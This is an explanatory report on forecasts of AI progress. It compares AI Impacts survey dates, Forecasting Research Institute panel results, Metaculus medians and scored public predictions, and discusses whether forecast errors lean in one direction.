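Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest survey, lists the years in which respondents thought the chance of such machines existing would reach 50 percent.

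| Answers collected | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts did not publish the last set of answers until September 2026, so they don't show how researchers reacted to the models of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778 respondents, gives the 2022 date as 2060 instead of 2059, a difference too small to matter.

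The largest shift came in the period that includes ChatGPT's release, though, as with public opinion, the surveys can't isolate its effect. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise their dates. If they knew they would say 2047 next year, they should say it now. Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates therefore suggest that researchers were slow to take in the evidence. But if earlier and later revisions were equally likely, three in a row would go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

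The answers also depend heavily on the question. When asked when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, respondents gave a 50 percent chance by 2164 in the 2022 survey, by 2116 in the 2023 survey and by 2098 in the latest. That last date is 56 years later than the one for every task, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. It combines the answers to both questions from an earlier edition and reports a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

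It is also unclear which way the choice of respondents biases the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, but Portfolio reports that the latest edition probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Only about 10 percent of the people invited replied.

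In a newer, much smaller survey, the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. That is 23 people, and the margin of error would be about eight points even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random.

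### Forecasting panels and platforms

Some forecasts can already be checked, though the researchers' 50 percent dates are decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores predictions that 169 people made between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Thirty-eight questions had an answer by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more.

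According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored far higher on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension than experts and superforecasters had expected. The experts had given the mathematics result a 21 percent chance, and the superforecasters 9 percent. Both groups did worse on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, and AI reached the standard in July 2025. Their Brier scores on that question were about 0.84 and 0.95, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

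The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which it published in June 2026, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent), so the year with an even chance must be later.

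AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date even though their definition is harder to meet, because it also covers physical work and cost. The groups were different people answering at different times, but the contrast is another reason not to treat any of these years as precise.

The panel's results have also been misreported. Panellists chose among descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the first report presented their answers as ordinary probabilities. According to the correction in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid" as the best match. This isn't a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, because every expert could expect that share and still think rapid progress has almost no chance of happening. A critic adds in *A major flaw* (2025) that even the "slow" description comes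 close to AGI, so a panellist who expected much less had no suitable answer.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute judges from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress, so the panel seems to have repeated the mistake of 2022.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post and revise predictions, have moved the other way. One question asks when a "weakly general" AI will exist. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, score at least 90 percent on a test of common-sense language understanding, reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The median forecast moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was August 2028, based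 on about 1,800 forecasters. The median was October 2032 for another question, about the "first general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a complicated model car.

The predicted date can move later without forecasters losing confidence in AI. If they think an event has the same chance of happening each month until it occurs, their median date always stays the same distance away, so after eleven months it is eleven months later. Forecasters may also be partly predicting when someone will run the tests, since chatbots do very well on most examinations but somebody still has to put one system through all four.

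### Dated claims and what came of them

Public figures and bloggers made bolder claims than the panels did. The next table includes claims by Amodei and Shumer, along with two forum posts from spring 2025 that argued against early AGI. It also includes *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of very fast progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four colleagues in April 2025.

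| Prediction | Made | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports: AI progress is hitting a wall | Late 2024 | Reasoning models brought large gains | Wrong about progress, partly right about larger models |
| Commentators on GPT-5: AI may not get much better | August 2025 | Measured progress continued at least as fast | Wrong so far |
| Forum post: training on problems with checkable answers won't carry over much to other work | March 2025 | Large gains on checkable tasks, poor results on tasks that need judgment | Mostly holding |
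| Forum post: no AGI on 1 January 2030, and none imminent | April 2025 | Not due | Open |
| *AI 2027*: agents score 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | April 2025 | About 75% | Too high |
| *AI 2027*: AI outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 | April 2025 | Not due | Open |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too early |
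| Amodei: AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2025 | Effects so far small or disputed | Open until 2030 |
| Shumer: AI will do nearly perfectly in six months what it half does today | February 2026 | No direct test, but the trend was too slow | Probably wrong |
| Shumer: AI works alone for days within a year | February 2026 | At least 16 hours in May 2026 | Open, on course |
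| Shumer: the capability for massive disruption could arrive by the end of 2026 | February 2026 | No agreed test | Not scorable |

Reports that AI had hit a "wall" began in November 2024, when journalists wrote that the newest large models had improved less than their developers had hoped. OpenAI announced the reasoning model o3 on 20 December, and the next day, according to *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, four major American news outlets carried headlines suggesting that progress was slowing. The reporters were right that making models larger was bringing smaller gains, as GPT-4.5 confirmed two months later, but the headlines were wrong because developers had found another way to improve models.

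The same post takes back its author's June 2024 forecast that next-generation models such as GPT-5 would disappoint. The reversal may have been premature, because GPT-5 did disappoint many people when it came out. As evidence for faster progress, the post also cites a paper by an MIT student which claimed that scientists using AI discovered 44 percent more materials, but MIT later concluded that the paper should be withdrawn.

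GPT-5's reception in August 2025 partly reflected problems with the product. A fault on launch day sent many questions to weaker versions of the model, and some users missed the friendlier GPT-4o. People also compared GPT-5 with o3, which was only a few months old, although its name suggested a comparison with GPT-4. On METR's tests, GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4 and close to the existing trend. The writer Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better than this. That was a question rather than a prediction that can be scored, but sixteen months later AI does seem to have got much better.

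The forum post of March 2025 predicted that reinforcement learning would produce reliable tools for particular tasks but wouldn't generalise much beyond work that is easy to check. The models' poor judgment in METR's November tests supports this, while GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts somewhat against it. The author gave no probability, but readers put the broad picture at 60, 70 and 80 percent, and those estimates can be scored.

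In April 2025 another forum user predicted that there would be no AGI at the start of 2030. One of the user's main reasons was that leading models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2, where they now score over 90 percent. The prediction could still come true, and the user said at the time that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system was AGI. A second reason, that AI had little clear effect on productivity, has held up better. The user also predicted that AGI wouldn't be "imminent" by then, which will be hard to judge because people disagree about whether AGI is imminent now.

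In early 2026, the *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions for 2025. Most of the events in the scenario were on track, but the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 23 months between publication and the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027 would become about 35, moving the date to March 2028. The team chose what to grade, so an outsider might have been stricter. The scenario also missed on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but that miss is less clear because OpenAI found in 2026 that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions.

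*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves its team's expected dates slightly earlier. It forecasts an "Automated Coder", defined as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Companies will probably never face that choice, so someone will have to estimate whether the forecast has come true.

Amodei didn't specify whose code his forecast covered. For the whole industry, it was clearly wrong by September 2025, when his six months ended. That October, he said it had come true inside Anthropic. But the company's figure for May 2026 was "over 80 percent" of merged code, and it would presumably have said so if it had passed 90 percent. He was still much closer than someone who had expected AI to remain a minor aid to programmers.

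METR's success curve allows a rough check of Shumer's six-month rule. In the simple case where the curve's β equals 1, raising success from 50 to 95 percent on tasks of a given length requires a time horizon 19 times longer, or 4.2 doublings. For that to happen in six months, the horizon would have to double every 43 days, about twice as fast as METR's fastest published trend.

### Whether the errors lean one way

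These predictions don't establish that people generally expect too little of AI on tests and too much of it in the economy. The superforecasters and experts of 2022 did expect too little on tests, but *AI 2027* predicted test scores that were too high. The sceptics in the table expected too little and the enthusiasts too much, which is unsurprising because they were chosen for their views. Well-known predictions are also an unusual selection, because people enjoy retelling the ones that failed badly.

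The set is also too small. If eight independent forecasts were each equally likely to be too high or too low, six or more would err in the same direction about 29 percent of the time. And the forecasts aren't independent, because a single new training method can raise the scores on several tests in the same year. The 2022 tournament is better evidence, since its organisers fixed the questions in advance and recorded everyone's answers, but only a few of its questions were about AI.

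There is even less evidence about the accuracy of economic forecasts. Most of the striking ones come from people who run AI companies or write about them, and the deadlines for those forecasts haven't passed. A fairer comparison would ask the same people about both test scores and the economy, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has begun to do. Its experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, according to Portfolio, while the public's median estimate is 10 percent.
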